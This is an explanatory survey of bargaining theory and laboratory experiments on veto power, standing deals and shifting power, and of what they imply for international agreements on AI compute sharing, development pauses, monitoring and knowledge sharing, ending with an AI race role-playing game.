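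Battaglini and Palfrey (2006), in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics*, ran the first experiment on such standing deals, with 57 students at Princeton in groups of three. Each round, every member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted between it and the standing deal. A die roll decided whether the game continued, with a 75 per cent chance of another round in most sessions and 83 per cent in one. The higher chance made groups in that session more "patient", because future rounds counted for more.

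When members could propose any division of the 60 units, one member got most of them in only 10 per cent of outcomes in the patient groups and 26 per cent in the less patient groups. Equal or nearly equal deals made up 43 per cent of outcomes in the patient groups and 10 per cent in the less patient ones. Patient groups that reached such a deal kept it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for less patient groups. The patient results come from a single session of 12 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

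Battaglini and Palfrey suggest that people made equal deals because they dislike swings in income. Someone who takes all 60 units this year will probably have nothing next year, whereas a deal that gives everyone 20 is hard to overturn. A health ministry that runs its hospital systems on the shared cluster would have the same reason to prefer a third of it every year to all of it one year in three. Battaglini and Palfrey do not attribute the equal deals to fairness, which seemed to matter in the two-party experiments. Between 83 and 92 per cent of votes in these sessions went to whichever option paid the voter more straight away.

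The available options also had a large effect. In two sessions, members could choose among only four divisions, one of which gave each member 20. When each of the other three gave two members 30 and the third nothing, groups chose the equal split in 8 per cent of outcomes, because two members could always gain by leaving someone out. When each of the other three gave one member 30 and the rest 15, groups chose the equal split in 63 per cent of outcomes. A secretariat that draws up the options can therefore shape the result without having a vote.

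### A member who can say no

A veto player can stop any change it dislikes. In 1945, delegates from smaller countries worried that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would use their vetoes to impose decisions as well as to block them. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) shows how a veto player can impose decisions when each deal stands until the members replace it.

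Suppose three states have 20 units each. V has a veto, and a proposal passes with V's vote and one other. V proposes 35 for itself, 25 for A and nothing for B, and A agrees. When V next has the chance to propose, it offers B 5 units and takes 55, leaving A with nothing. B agrees because it has no units. V can then win A's vote by offering one unit, and keep 59. A and B cannot reverse these steps without V's consent.

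If A looks ahead, it will see that the first step leaves it in a weak position and ask for more than 25, so patience slows V down. Patience may not stop V, though, because Nunnari's model always has an equilibrium in which V ends up with nearly everything, whatever the starting point. A deal that gives V everything is the only one that lasts when members are impatient, but when they are patient, there are also equilibria in which the others keep a substantial share.

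Nunnari tested this on 96 students at the University of California San Diego, again in groups of three with 60 units to divide, but with one member of each group holding a veto. Half of the students played with a 50 per cent chance of another round and half with a 75 per cent chance. The veto player got a substantial share in about 88 per cent of outcomes, while both of the others got one in only about 22 per cent. The veto player's average share rose as a game went on, and faster in the groups with a 50 per cent chance of another round. Once the veto player held at least two-thirds of the units, the group moved away from such a deal only 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

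The other two members still often kept a share. Deals that gave everyone at least a quarter survived from one round to the next 80 per cent of the time in patient groups and 55 per cent in less patient ones, although the theory predicts they should collapse at once. The economists Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin offer one explanation. In their model, patient parties divide indivisible objects, and members without a veto protect each other because each knows that if another loses its share, it will be next. An AI body that hands out whole machines or licences may be closer to this case than one that divides computing hours.

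In Nunnari's model, limiting how often the veto player can propose only slows its gains, and it still ends up with nearly everything. If only the others can propose, its share stays where it started. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, find that a veto player can even gain by letting the others propose more often. When each of them can propose, each is tempted to make a deal with the veto player at the other's expense, which can break up their cooperation. Sethi and Verriest's model fits the existing experimental data better than earlier ones, but nobody seems to have tested it in a new experiment.

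### Keeping the right to propose

A chair who wins reappointment can keep the right to propose for years. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020), in *Persistence of power*, studied this with 105 students at New York University. Groups of three divided 200 tokens in each of several rounds. In some sessions, a random draw picked a new proposer each round. In others, a proposer whose proposal passed kept the role if a majority agreed. No deal stayed in force from one round to the next, so a member could carry over only the right to propose.

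In groups that could keep their proposer, the same person proposed in all four of the rounds studied 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when proposers were drawn at random. The usual theory predicts that this difference in rules will not matter. Under either rule, the proposer should keep 147 tokens and give 53 to one partner, and the others should then vote the proposer out in the hope of taking over.

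| | Random proposer | Members can keep the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that left one member out | 27.9% | 57.8% |
| Deals that included all three | 72.1% | 41.8% |
| First proposer's average earnings | 265 tokens | 355 tokens |

Proposers kept their position by rewarding one partner. A proposer who left someone out chose the same partner again in 89.6 per cent of cases, and usually offered the same share. Most of these pairs split the tokens equally, so the proposer took about 100 instead of the predicted 147 but made up for the smaller share by remaining proposer. The excluded member tended to remain excluded and often got nothing. Average payoffs clustered around nothing, a third of the tokens and half.

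Repeated voting also changed behaviour when the proposer was chosen at random. Most groups leave someone out in a single vote, but nearly three-quarters of the deals in these repeated votes included everyone. Members who expect to meet again can agree to share, and a rotating chair seems to make this easier. But a few laboratory rounds don't give anyone time to build up the expertise that might make a long-serving chair worth keeping.

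### Talks in public and in private

Members in that experiment could chat before each proposal, with the whole group or with one other person. *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, by Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, tested how such talk affects deals in groups of three. The last deal stayed in force, and members could propose any division, as in Battaglini and Palfrey's experiment. Without any talk, most deals included everyone, and fewer than a third included only a bare majority of two. When members could talk privately, nearly half of deals included only two members. When they could talk only in public, such deals almost vanished. Both kinds of talk made coalitions last longer.

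Experiments with single votes suggest why. In five-member committees that decided by majority, members competed for a place in the deal by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer picked those who asked for least. Proposers took considerably more than in committees that could not talk, and the results came close to Baron and Ferejohn's prediction. In committees that needed unanimity, members talked mostly in public and mostly about fairness. With communication, their deals were more equal and they agreed faster.

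A weak state with little to offer for a place in the coalition should prefer open sessions, while a state that expects to write the proposals should prefer private talks. An AI body could require members to send their offers in writing to everyone, but it could not prevent private calls between governments as an experimenter can. The requirement would at least let excluded members see which offers they had to beat.

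### When a bad deal becomes the precedent

Standing deals can matter without any vote. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two parties who divide something of fixed value in every round. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand of at least half, for example by announcing it publicly. If one party commits and the other stays flexible, the committed party gets what it demanded. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole, neither gets anything that round. If both stay flexible, they divide it as they did last time. A party that accepts a bad deal once will therefore start the next round from it.

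Pei shows that keeping the last deal in force can make the parties less greedy if they are patient and the cost of commitment is low, even though a party that wins everything once can go on winning. In some equilibria, both demand exactly half in almost every round. If the precedent instead changed for reasons outside the parties' control, neither would ever commit to less than the whole.

In an invented example, two states share a cluster worth 1 a year, their discount factor is 0.99 and making a public commitment lowers a state's payoff by 0.01. A secure half in every future year is then worth about 50. A state that expects the other to demand half could gain 0.01 by staying flexible. But if the other demanded everything, the flexible state would get nothing that year and, in Pei's equilibrium, nothing in later years. It would lose about 50 for a gain of 0.01, so a chance of about one in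 5,000 that the other demands everything is enough to make it defend its half. Both states then demand half in about 99 years out of 100.

The threat that sustains this arrangement is that once a very unequal precedent exists, the favoured party keeps its advantage. Carrying out this threat does not require either side to waste resources on revenge. A long quarrel that hurt both sides would deter less, because both would have a reason to end it.

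Pei proves only that such equilibria exist. In other equilibria, both sides keep making incompatible demands, and nobody has tested the model in a laboratory. The two parties in the model are equally patient and equally strong in every round, unlike most pairs of states that share AI resources. Still, the model helps explain why a government might refuse a slightly unfair annual contract even when it is better than no contract. If next year's talks start from this year's terms, a small concession can add up to a large loss over time.

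### Who could hold out in an AI body?

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft puts an Executive Council led by the United States and China in charge. If only those two vote, majority rule requires both to agree, just as unanimity does, so either can block a decision.

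When two countries negotiate a limit on AI training, which one gains from holding out depends on what happens if they don't agree. If the limit lapses unless both renew it, as in Finke's proposal, the country that wants it gone has the advantage. If it stays in force until both agree to change it, the other country can ask for something in return for relaxing it. Even a standing limit may weaken without a vote, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed cap on compute allows more capable systems every year. A country that wants looser rules could then block every attempt to tighten the cap.

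Suppose other states had votes, but only the United States and China had vetoes. Neither would accept a cut in its own share of chips or computing time without getting something in return, so the easiest deals between them would be at the other states' expense. Nunnari's results are for a single veto player, so we can't use them to predict how far this would go. The other states would be safer if the founding treaty guaranteed them minimum shares that an ordinary vote could not change.

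Other bodies give more votes to members that pay more, as EuroHPC does for decisions about its machines. If the European Union has paid for half of a machine, nothing that needs more than half of the votes can pass without it. A member has a veto whenever the rest can't reach the threshold, even if no rule grants one. Nunnari gives the example of the United States in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In the Fund it has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent.

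Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, shows how much the voting threshold matters. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes. On major questions, the interim agreement required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so the Americans needed some foreign support and the other members could not pass a proposal without them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. A proposal could pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of all but three of the board's governors, regardless of their voting shares.

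| Voting rule | Who can block a proposal alone | Whom the others can overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Five states, one vote each, majority | Nobody | Any two states |
| Five states, unanimity | Every state | Nobody |
| Council of the United States and China | Either of them | Every state without a seat |
| EuroHPC machine half paid for by the EU, majority | The EU | Countries that paid a small part |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States | Members with up to 26.5 per cent of the votes |
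| Intelsat, from 1973 | A member with over a third of the votes, unless all but three governors oppose it | Up to three governors, if all the others agree |

A small contributor may have more influence than its votes suggest. If three states hold 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the votes and a simple majority decides, any two of them can pass a proposal, so the smallest state is as useful a partner as either of the others. If the threshold is two-thirds, each large state has a veto, and together they can pass a proposal without the small one. In the experiments covered by the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Baron and Ferejohn's model fitted the results better than the rule that members get shares in proportion to their votes. In another experiment, under weighted voting, members who represented small states got more per head than those from large states.

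Contributors may not need extra votes to get a fair return. In one set of experiments, students paid into a common pot, which the experimenter doubled, and then divided it by majority vote. In theory nobody should contribute, but contributions rose as the students gained experience, and they got shares roughly in proportion to what they had put in. When the group agreed on the division before anyone paid, contributions fell towards zero. A compute pool might therefore do better to divide the hours after members contribute, but its members would have to trust a future majority with much larger sums than the students did.

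Higher voting thresholds also help when members are deciding on something that benefits everyone. In one experiment, committees of five could spend a budget on private payments or on a lasting public good. They invested more in the public good when a proposal needed more votes, because a proposer who has to please more members does better by offering something they all value. This is an argument for high thresholds on shared safety research, as long as the work can wait, since high thresholds tend to slow agreement.

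A body that can't avoid giving someone a veto can still change what happens when a vote fails. In the example of 60 units, suppose that each year's deal expires and that a failed vote gives every state 20, whatever it had the year before. When V proposed, it could then get at most about 40, by giving one partner the 20 it would get from a failed vote and the third state nothing. When another state proposed, V would get about 20. If each state is equally likely to propose, V would average about 27 instead of moving towards 60. The members would have to agree on this fallback before anyone had a large share to protect, because afterwards V could veto it.

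## Why does a deal that suits everyone today fall apart later?

Parties that share a cluster or trade in chips usually expect to deal with each other again, and political scientists have mostly thought this helps them cooperate. Suppose two states each gain $10 million a year from a pact. A state that cheats gains $15 million once, and the other then ends the pact. If the pact were going to end after a year anyway, cheating would earn more. If there is at least a one in three chance each year that the pact will continue for another, an honest state earns at least as much on average. Political scientists call the weight that parties give to later rounds the "shadow of the future", and they usually think a longer shadow makes deals easier to keep.

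Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states must agree on a deal before they can keep it. The longer a deal will bind them, the more its terms matter, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones.

### Holding out for terms that will last

Suppose two states want to share a cluster but disagree over how to divide its hours. Each would gain $10 million a year more from its own division than from the other's, and each loses $20 million for every year without a deal. If the deal will last one year, a state that holds out for more than six months loses more than it could win. If the deal will last ten years, it could hold out for almost five and still come out ahead.

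In Fearon's model, two states have only two possible deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the average wait. In one of his examples, leaders discount future payoffs by 10 per cent a year, and even in the slowest equilibrium they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula would give an average wait of five years and an 18 per cent chance of agreeing within a year.

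The evidence comes mainly from trade and arms talks. In the world trade round that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions just before the American delegation's authority from Congress expired. Two rounds later, they let three such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon interprets this as the reasoning of a side that expects to outlast its rival.

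These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, because Fearon had no good measure of how much each government cared about the future. The restriction to two deals also matters, because when the parties can divide the gains finely and know each other's position, they agree at once in Rubinstein's model. If they don't know each other's position, theory allows both quick agreement and long delay.

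Fearon also notes that governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce. Historians therefore find many talks that stalled over terms and few that stalled over the risk of cheating, but this doesn't mean cheating is the smaller problem.

Shorter deals, such as a contract for a single generation of chips, can reduce holding out. But they soon have to be renegotiated, and by then one party may be stronger.

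### When one side is getting stronger

In an invented example, states A and B share a pie worth 100 in each period. A can reject a division and try to take everything, through a war or by seizing the shared cluster. Each side then loses 15, and the winner keeps every remaining pie. A's chance of winning is 0.7 now but only 0.3 in the next period, when B makes the offers.

With two periods, forcing the issue now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 to A. If A waits, it can get at most the whole first pie now, which is worth 100. In the second period, forcing the issue would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to A, so B will offer exactly 15. Waiting is therefore worth at most 115, and A forces the issue now.

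Both sides end up worse off. B gets 45 on average, though it would gladly let A have the first pie and 30 of the second, which would give A 130 and leave B with 70. But once A is weak, B has no reason to hand over the 30, and A knows it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot commit now to not using that strength.

| Periods | A's later chance of winning | Forcing now | The most A can get by waiting | Does the deal hold? |
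|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 125 | 115 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 125 | 135 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 195 | 185 | No |

If A loses less strength, the two-period deal holds, but adding a third period makes it fail again. With more pies still to come, A's present advantage is worth more, and B can still hand over only one pie before A weakens. So a longer future can make a deal less stable even when nothing else changes.

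The right to make offers matters here too. If A kept it, A would have to leave B only what B could get by force. Waiting would then be worth 145 to A in the first row and 215 in the last, and both deals would hold. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a condition under which no such arrangement helps. A deal must fail if the amount the rising side could seize by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than a fight would destroy. With three periods and a later chance of 0.3, B could seize 75 now and 125 a period later, a rise of 50, while a fight would destroy only 30. Even if A made every offer, it could get at most 175 by waiting, compared with 195 by using force now.

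Powell shows that a deal can also fall apart when a concession itself shifts power. A state that gives up a strategic hill will then face a stronger neighbour. A government that lets a rival buy a very large cluster takes a similar risk, since the rival may use it to build systems that make its later demands harder to refuse.

Powell also argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. If two states both want the only site with enough electricity, they could draw lots, weighted by each one's chance of winning a fight, and avoid the losses of actually fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw could still fight.

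### An experiment with a shrinking advantage

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this with 72 students in 2009. In each pair, one student proposed how to divide a dollar and the other accepted or refused. A refusal led to a lottery that cost each of them 20 cents, and the winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The responder had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30 per cent from the second round on. The chance of another round was 70 per cent for half of the students and 30 per cent for the other half.

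When another round was likely, refusing the first offer was worth about $2.13 to the responder, while accepting the whole first dollar and then the small shares a weak responder could expect was worth only $1.56. In theory, responders should therefore refuse every first offer. When another round was unlikely, refusing was worth 80 cents, and an offer of 73 cents should have been just enough to prevent it.

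Each student met each of the other 11 in the session, then repeated the whole sequence. Results were closer to the theory the second time, when the students knew the game.

| First-round offers | Refused when another round was likely | Refused when it was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 50 cents | 61% | 45% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents | 61% | 35% |

The difference across all offers is modest, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The differences for generous offers are much more reliable. The first time through, the two groups refused about equally often overall, but responders facing a longer future were already more likely to turn down offers of at least 70 cents (43 per cent against 24 per cent).

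The exact predictions failed. Responders accepted more than a third of the offers they were predicted to refuse. When another round was unlikely, proposers offered 63 cents on average, ten cents too little, which probably explains some of the refusals in that group. Proposers who faced a longer future did offer more, as if to buy off the other side, but they didn't offer enough.

Tingley also ran the version with a longer future in a game theory class. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games refused 9 percentage points more often than students who played before it, but the margin of error ran from 5 points fewer to 25 points more. The lecture did not appear to make them more cooperative, even though its main example showed how repetition helps people cooperate.

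The students had no way to bind themselves, so the experiment tests the problem but not the remedies. They also knew exactly when the shift would come and how large it would be, whereas governments have to guess. A state that is unsure whether its rival will overtake it may prefer to wait.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over a rival's AI progress, though they have rarely had a stronger reason to watch a rival's growth. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They would also have to attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The danger will become harder to dismiss as AI improves, but the nuclear risk will remain. Milder preventive steps carry much less risk. For example, a supplier can cut off a customer that may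 soon make its own chips, or end a partnership while it still holds most of the technology.

### Would rivals want to pause at all?

Shifts in power would threaten a pause on the most advanced AI more than any other deal, because a pause is meant to hold back a technology that could change who is strongest. Critics often say no state would want a pause, because each would do better to keep developing AI whatever the others did.

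Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model in which two states each choose once between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. If no AI system escapes human control, the winner scores 1. The loser scores 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if some of the benefits reach it. If a system does escape, both states suffer a loss of C. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

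The formulas give three ranges of C for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and small differences in ability nearly decide the race. Below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, a mutual pause would become stable at a C of about 0.8. Greater uncertainty about who can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive.

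Two unequal parties can end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, rivals can race even when each expects to lose by it, because coming second would be worse. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they don't change those incentives. The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Roussel and colleagues also find that states race when they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. Whether states race therefore depends on how governments compare those two outcomes.

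Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried, citing polls, researchers' public statements and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up, starting with Britain in November 2023. This is weak evidence for a pause, because it shows concern about AI but not how much a government would give up to avoid the danger, which is what the model depends on. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that each state in their model moves only once, whereas real states could reconsider every month.

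### A pause that gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause could last if both sides wanted one. Gan starts from Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause the development of advanced AI in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable but continue their safety research.

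During the pause, the visible gap between the leader and the follower stays the same, so neither appears to be getting stronger. But both keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips to use. In Gan's example, a follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started after a year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The first figure is 12 months rather than six because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it catches up.

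The leader therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond. Gan gives each side a score of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A side that gets away with cheating scores 3.2, and a side that waits while the other advances scores 0.6. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the other side restarts and the cheater scores 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is about 32 per cent, because the cheater's average score is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for pausing.

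With 12 months to search, inspectors can reach 32 per cent at a cost of about 0.86 to each side. With 5.7 months, they must search about twice as intensively, at a cost of 1.8 to each side. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so both governments would reject inspections at that cost. The cost reaches 1.5 when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
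|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Two months needed to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

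Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so cooperating is worth more and cheating is less tempting. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point where the model stops applying, not where cooperation fails. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and with 4.2 months left, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Most of the inputs are assumptions, and Gan presents the example as a scenario.

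| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag, and time to catch a leader that stops | 6 and 12 months | Judgements by the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Assumed |
| Risk of catastrophe if neither, one or both advance | 10, 20 and 40 per cent | Assumed |
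| Value of surviving, and of control over AI | 1 and 4 | Assumed, with no evidence to guide them |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 for each expected discovery per month | Assumed |
| Follower's time to respond if the leader cheats | 12 months throughout | Assumed |
| Fall in the follower's catch-up time | From 12 to 5.7 months in two years | Calculated from the other inputs |

The time to respond shrinks because compute grows, and this result depends much less on these choices than the dates do. The dates can shift if, for example, the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader also shrinks, in which case cooperation could end in month 12.4.

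Many governments would also worry about a 32 per cent chance of detection, because about two in three secret programmes would go undetected. The pause would hold only if potential cheaters weighed the odds as the model assumes. Even at the start, a 50 per cent chance of detection would cost each side about 1.56, which is more than the pause is worth to it.

The model also assumes that getting ahead gives a cheater a lasting advantage. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader, and the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after its scheduled restart. The dates matter only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because the follower could use it to attack or dictate terms.

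Gan then replaces the assumed risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made restarting safe enough, and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4. Roussel and colleagues find that greater fear makes a pause more stable, but in Gan's model fear can also stop one side from responding when the other cheats.

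### Finding out in time

A withdrawal clause does little against secret programmes, because a cheater gives no notice. The parties have to detect cheating early enough to respond, and the time they have to do so shrinks as Gan's pause goes on. Inspectors who can find a programme within ten months are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan suggests that the parties could require faster detection over time or end the pause earlier.

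The parties could also limit new chips. Under the model, a secret programme would then no longer gain speed with each month of the pause. The limit would be expensive, however, because the same chips serve paying customers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two rivals who each see the other's actions only after a delay. Both can keep to a safe pace because each fears that the other will start racing once it discovers a breach. Outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR could shorten the delay by working inside the developers, which would make restraint possible in more situations. But both sides racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so even good monitoring can't guarantee cooperation.

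An agreement can reduce the reward for cheating as well as detect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one where breaking it first adds the least to a state's chance of winning the race. By this test, a treaty that leaves each side with huge idle clusters is less stable than one that limits their size, even if inspections are equally frequent under both.

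Monitoring has a drawback that Gan leaves out. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors in because it expected them to spy. The two countries first made progress where neither needed to enter the other's territory. Each could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from outside, so they banned those in 1963. Satellites later let each country count the other's missiles. According to Fearon, the main difficulty in the talks that led to the 1972 treaty was then agreeing on terms, such as which missiles to count.

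AI developers have similar secrets to protect, since an inspector who can confirm what a cluster is training may also learn how it is being trained. Monitoring can also be too expensive. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if the forces it needs to deter an attack would cost more over the years than a war. A government that pays for inspections every year could likewise decide that an open race would cost less, even if its rival had never cheated.

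### Smaller steps and weaker rivals

Sudden changes in strength do the most damage to a deal, so a party that controls the pace can often save the deal by slowing the change. In the three-period example, A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.5 in one step, and A forced the issue. If it fell to 0.6 in the second period and 0.5 in the third, waiting would be worth up to 100 + (0.6 × 200 − 15) = 205 to A, compared with 195 for forcing the issue. The deal would then hold, even though A would end up just as weak.

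A chip supplier can slow the change by spreading deliveries over several years. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) studies the harder case of knowledge, where an expert fears that a trained novice will become a competitor. A third party wants the training to happen, but neither it nor the expert can commit to future behaviour. In the best arrangement, the expert first hands over as much as possible for free, then teaches a little at a time, and the third party pays for each lesson as soon as it has verified it. If the parties are somewhat impatient, the novice never learns everything.

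This fits how China got technology from foreign carmakers, which had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies. A government that wants an AI company to train local engineers could copy the method, but it would have to keep paying for years and might never get the last part of the training. Small steps also don't help when nobody controls the change. In Gan's pause, neither side hands the other anything, and the danger comes from chips that each side installs for itself.

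The rising side could instead give up some of its future strength. If B agreed to limits that kept A's chance at 0.6 in both later periods, A would again get up to 205 by waiting. B would be left with 95, more than the 75 it could expect if A forced the issue. Tingley cites theoretical work by Chadefaux showing that bargaining over strength itself can remove the problem, but only if the other side can verify the limits.

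For a state that expects to lead in AI, this means promising not to use its advantage against others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, credible restraint would require great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, more modest steps might reassure them enough to prevent a preventive war. This favors making such commitments early, while adversaries still have doubts.

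### Sharing discoveries so that laggards stop

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leader compensate its rival by sharing knowledge. In their model, a leader and a laggard each decide in every period whether to do research, which can produce useful discoveries but also accidents that harm both. The first to reach a threshold of knowledge, unknown to both in advance, gains a large and lasting advantage.

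Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they race. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader can be sure of arriving first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Regular cash payments would fail in some cases where sharing discoveries works. Once the leader was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively, the leader would stop paying. The laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. A single large payment at the start would be no better, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

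Whether both sides accept a deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one high-stakes example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. When the gap is two discoveries, both accept the deal. When it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. The leader's willingness to share depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up, so the leader has no need to share.

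The historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help others with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager accept that protection by nuclear-armed allies also kept countries from building them, and that some critics blame civilian help for spreading weapons technology.

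Under the proposal, the laggard must accept that its rival will reach the decisive breakthrough first. The leader also continues its own research, so the deal prevents only the accidents that the laggard would have caused. A government that fears domination more than accidents may well prefer to race.

Sharing general discoveries would also work badly alongside a pause like Gan's, because the faster the follower learns from the leader, the sooner a secret programme can overtake the leader. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Sharing these discoveries therefore suits a deal in which only the follower stops. Two states that both pause would do better to share safety research, which in Gan's model makes the pause more valuable without helping a cheater. They would have to choose carefully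 what to share, because in practice work that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it more capable.

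## What happens when people or AI agents play out such negotiations?

Models of bargaining leave out events their builders did not anticipate, such as a line missing from a treaty or an election at the wrong moment. Role-playing games can include such events. Players act as governments and companies, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Researchers have also long had computer programs negotiate with one another, which lets them repeat the same talks hundreds of times. Since about 2023, many of these programs have been AI agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

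### A race around a table

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and similar organisations. At least 39 games included AI experts. Twenty-one groups were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight games were entirely online.

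The players usually formed four teams: the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. In every turn, each team chose two actions without seeing the others' choices and divided its research capacity among projects. A team could offer money, shared research, friendly regulation or a promise to hold back. It could also threaten a cyberattack, a blockade or war, and keep some of its moves secret. The facilitator decided the results, often with dice.

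Deals within one country were common. In quite a few games, for example, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy. Deals between the two countries were much rarer, and only a few games produced an agreement to slow down the most advanced AI or build it jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a large research capacity was not. Cheating was easier when the teams had put little effort into verification. In other games, the two governments started talking only when one side was close to winning, and they usually ran out of time to agree on terms.

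The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so there are no exact counts. They also relied on reports written for some clients and on memory.

Secret research and theft caused much of the damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw stolen models or research secrets in nearly every game, and a late theft could wipe out a lead that both sides had assumed in their talks. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, as Powell's theory of shifting power would predict. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that lets each government survive no matter who wins, but they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking it.

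In the games, American elections also disrupted agreements, particularly when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. But even American players were poor at switching between the two roles, so this result may reflect how they imagined the new president more than how a real president would behave.

Players' published recollections of one game show how several weaknesses can combine. Over six years of game time, the American team negotiated an agreement in which each government would stop its own country's company from making AI more capable, and all safety research would be public. Companies outside the game's four teams had not signed and kept making AI more capable. An early draft also required China to give up some of its hacking capacity. The Chinese player left that line out when copying the text into a later draft, and the American player, short of time, signed without noticing.

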